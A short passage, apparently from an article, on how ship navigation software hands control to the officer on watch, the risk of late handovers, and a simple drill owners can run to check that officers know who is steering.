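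A handover caused by the software's uncertainty is more dangerous, because it may come during a difficult encounter. SINTEF wants such handovers to be safe and timely, but the officer will get little notice if the software becomes uncertain only when a boat is half a mile away. Where such late handovers are likely, the officer should already be making the decisions and the ship should be going more slowly.

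Owners can test the whole arrangement with little effort. At random moments during a voyage, someone asks the officer, "Who would choose the next turn?" and compares the answer with the log. As with takeover drills, about 60 correct answers in a row would be good evidence that mistakes are rare. If officers keep giving wrong answers, the ship has too many modes or the display is unclear, and the owner should fix that before giving the software more authority.
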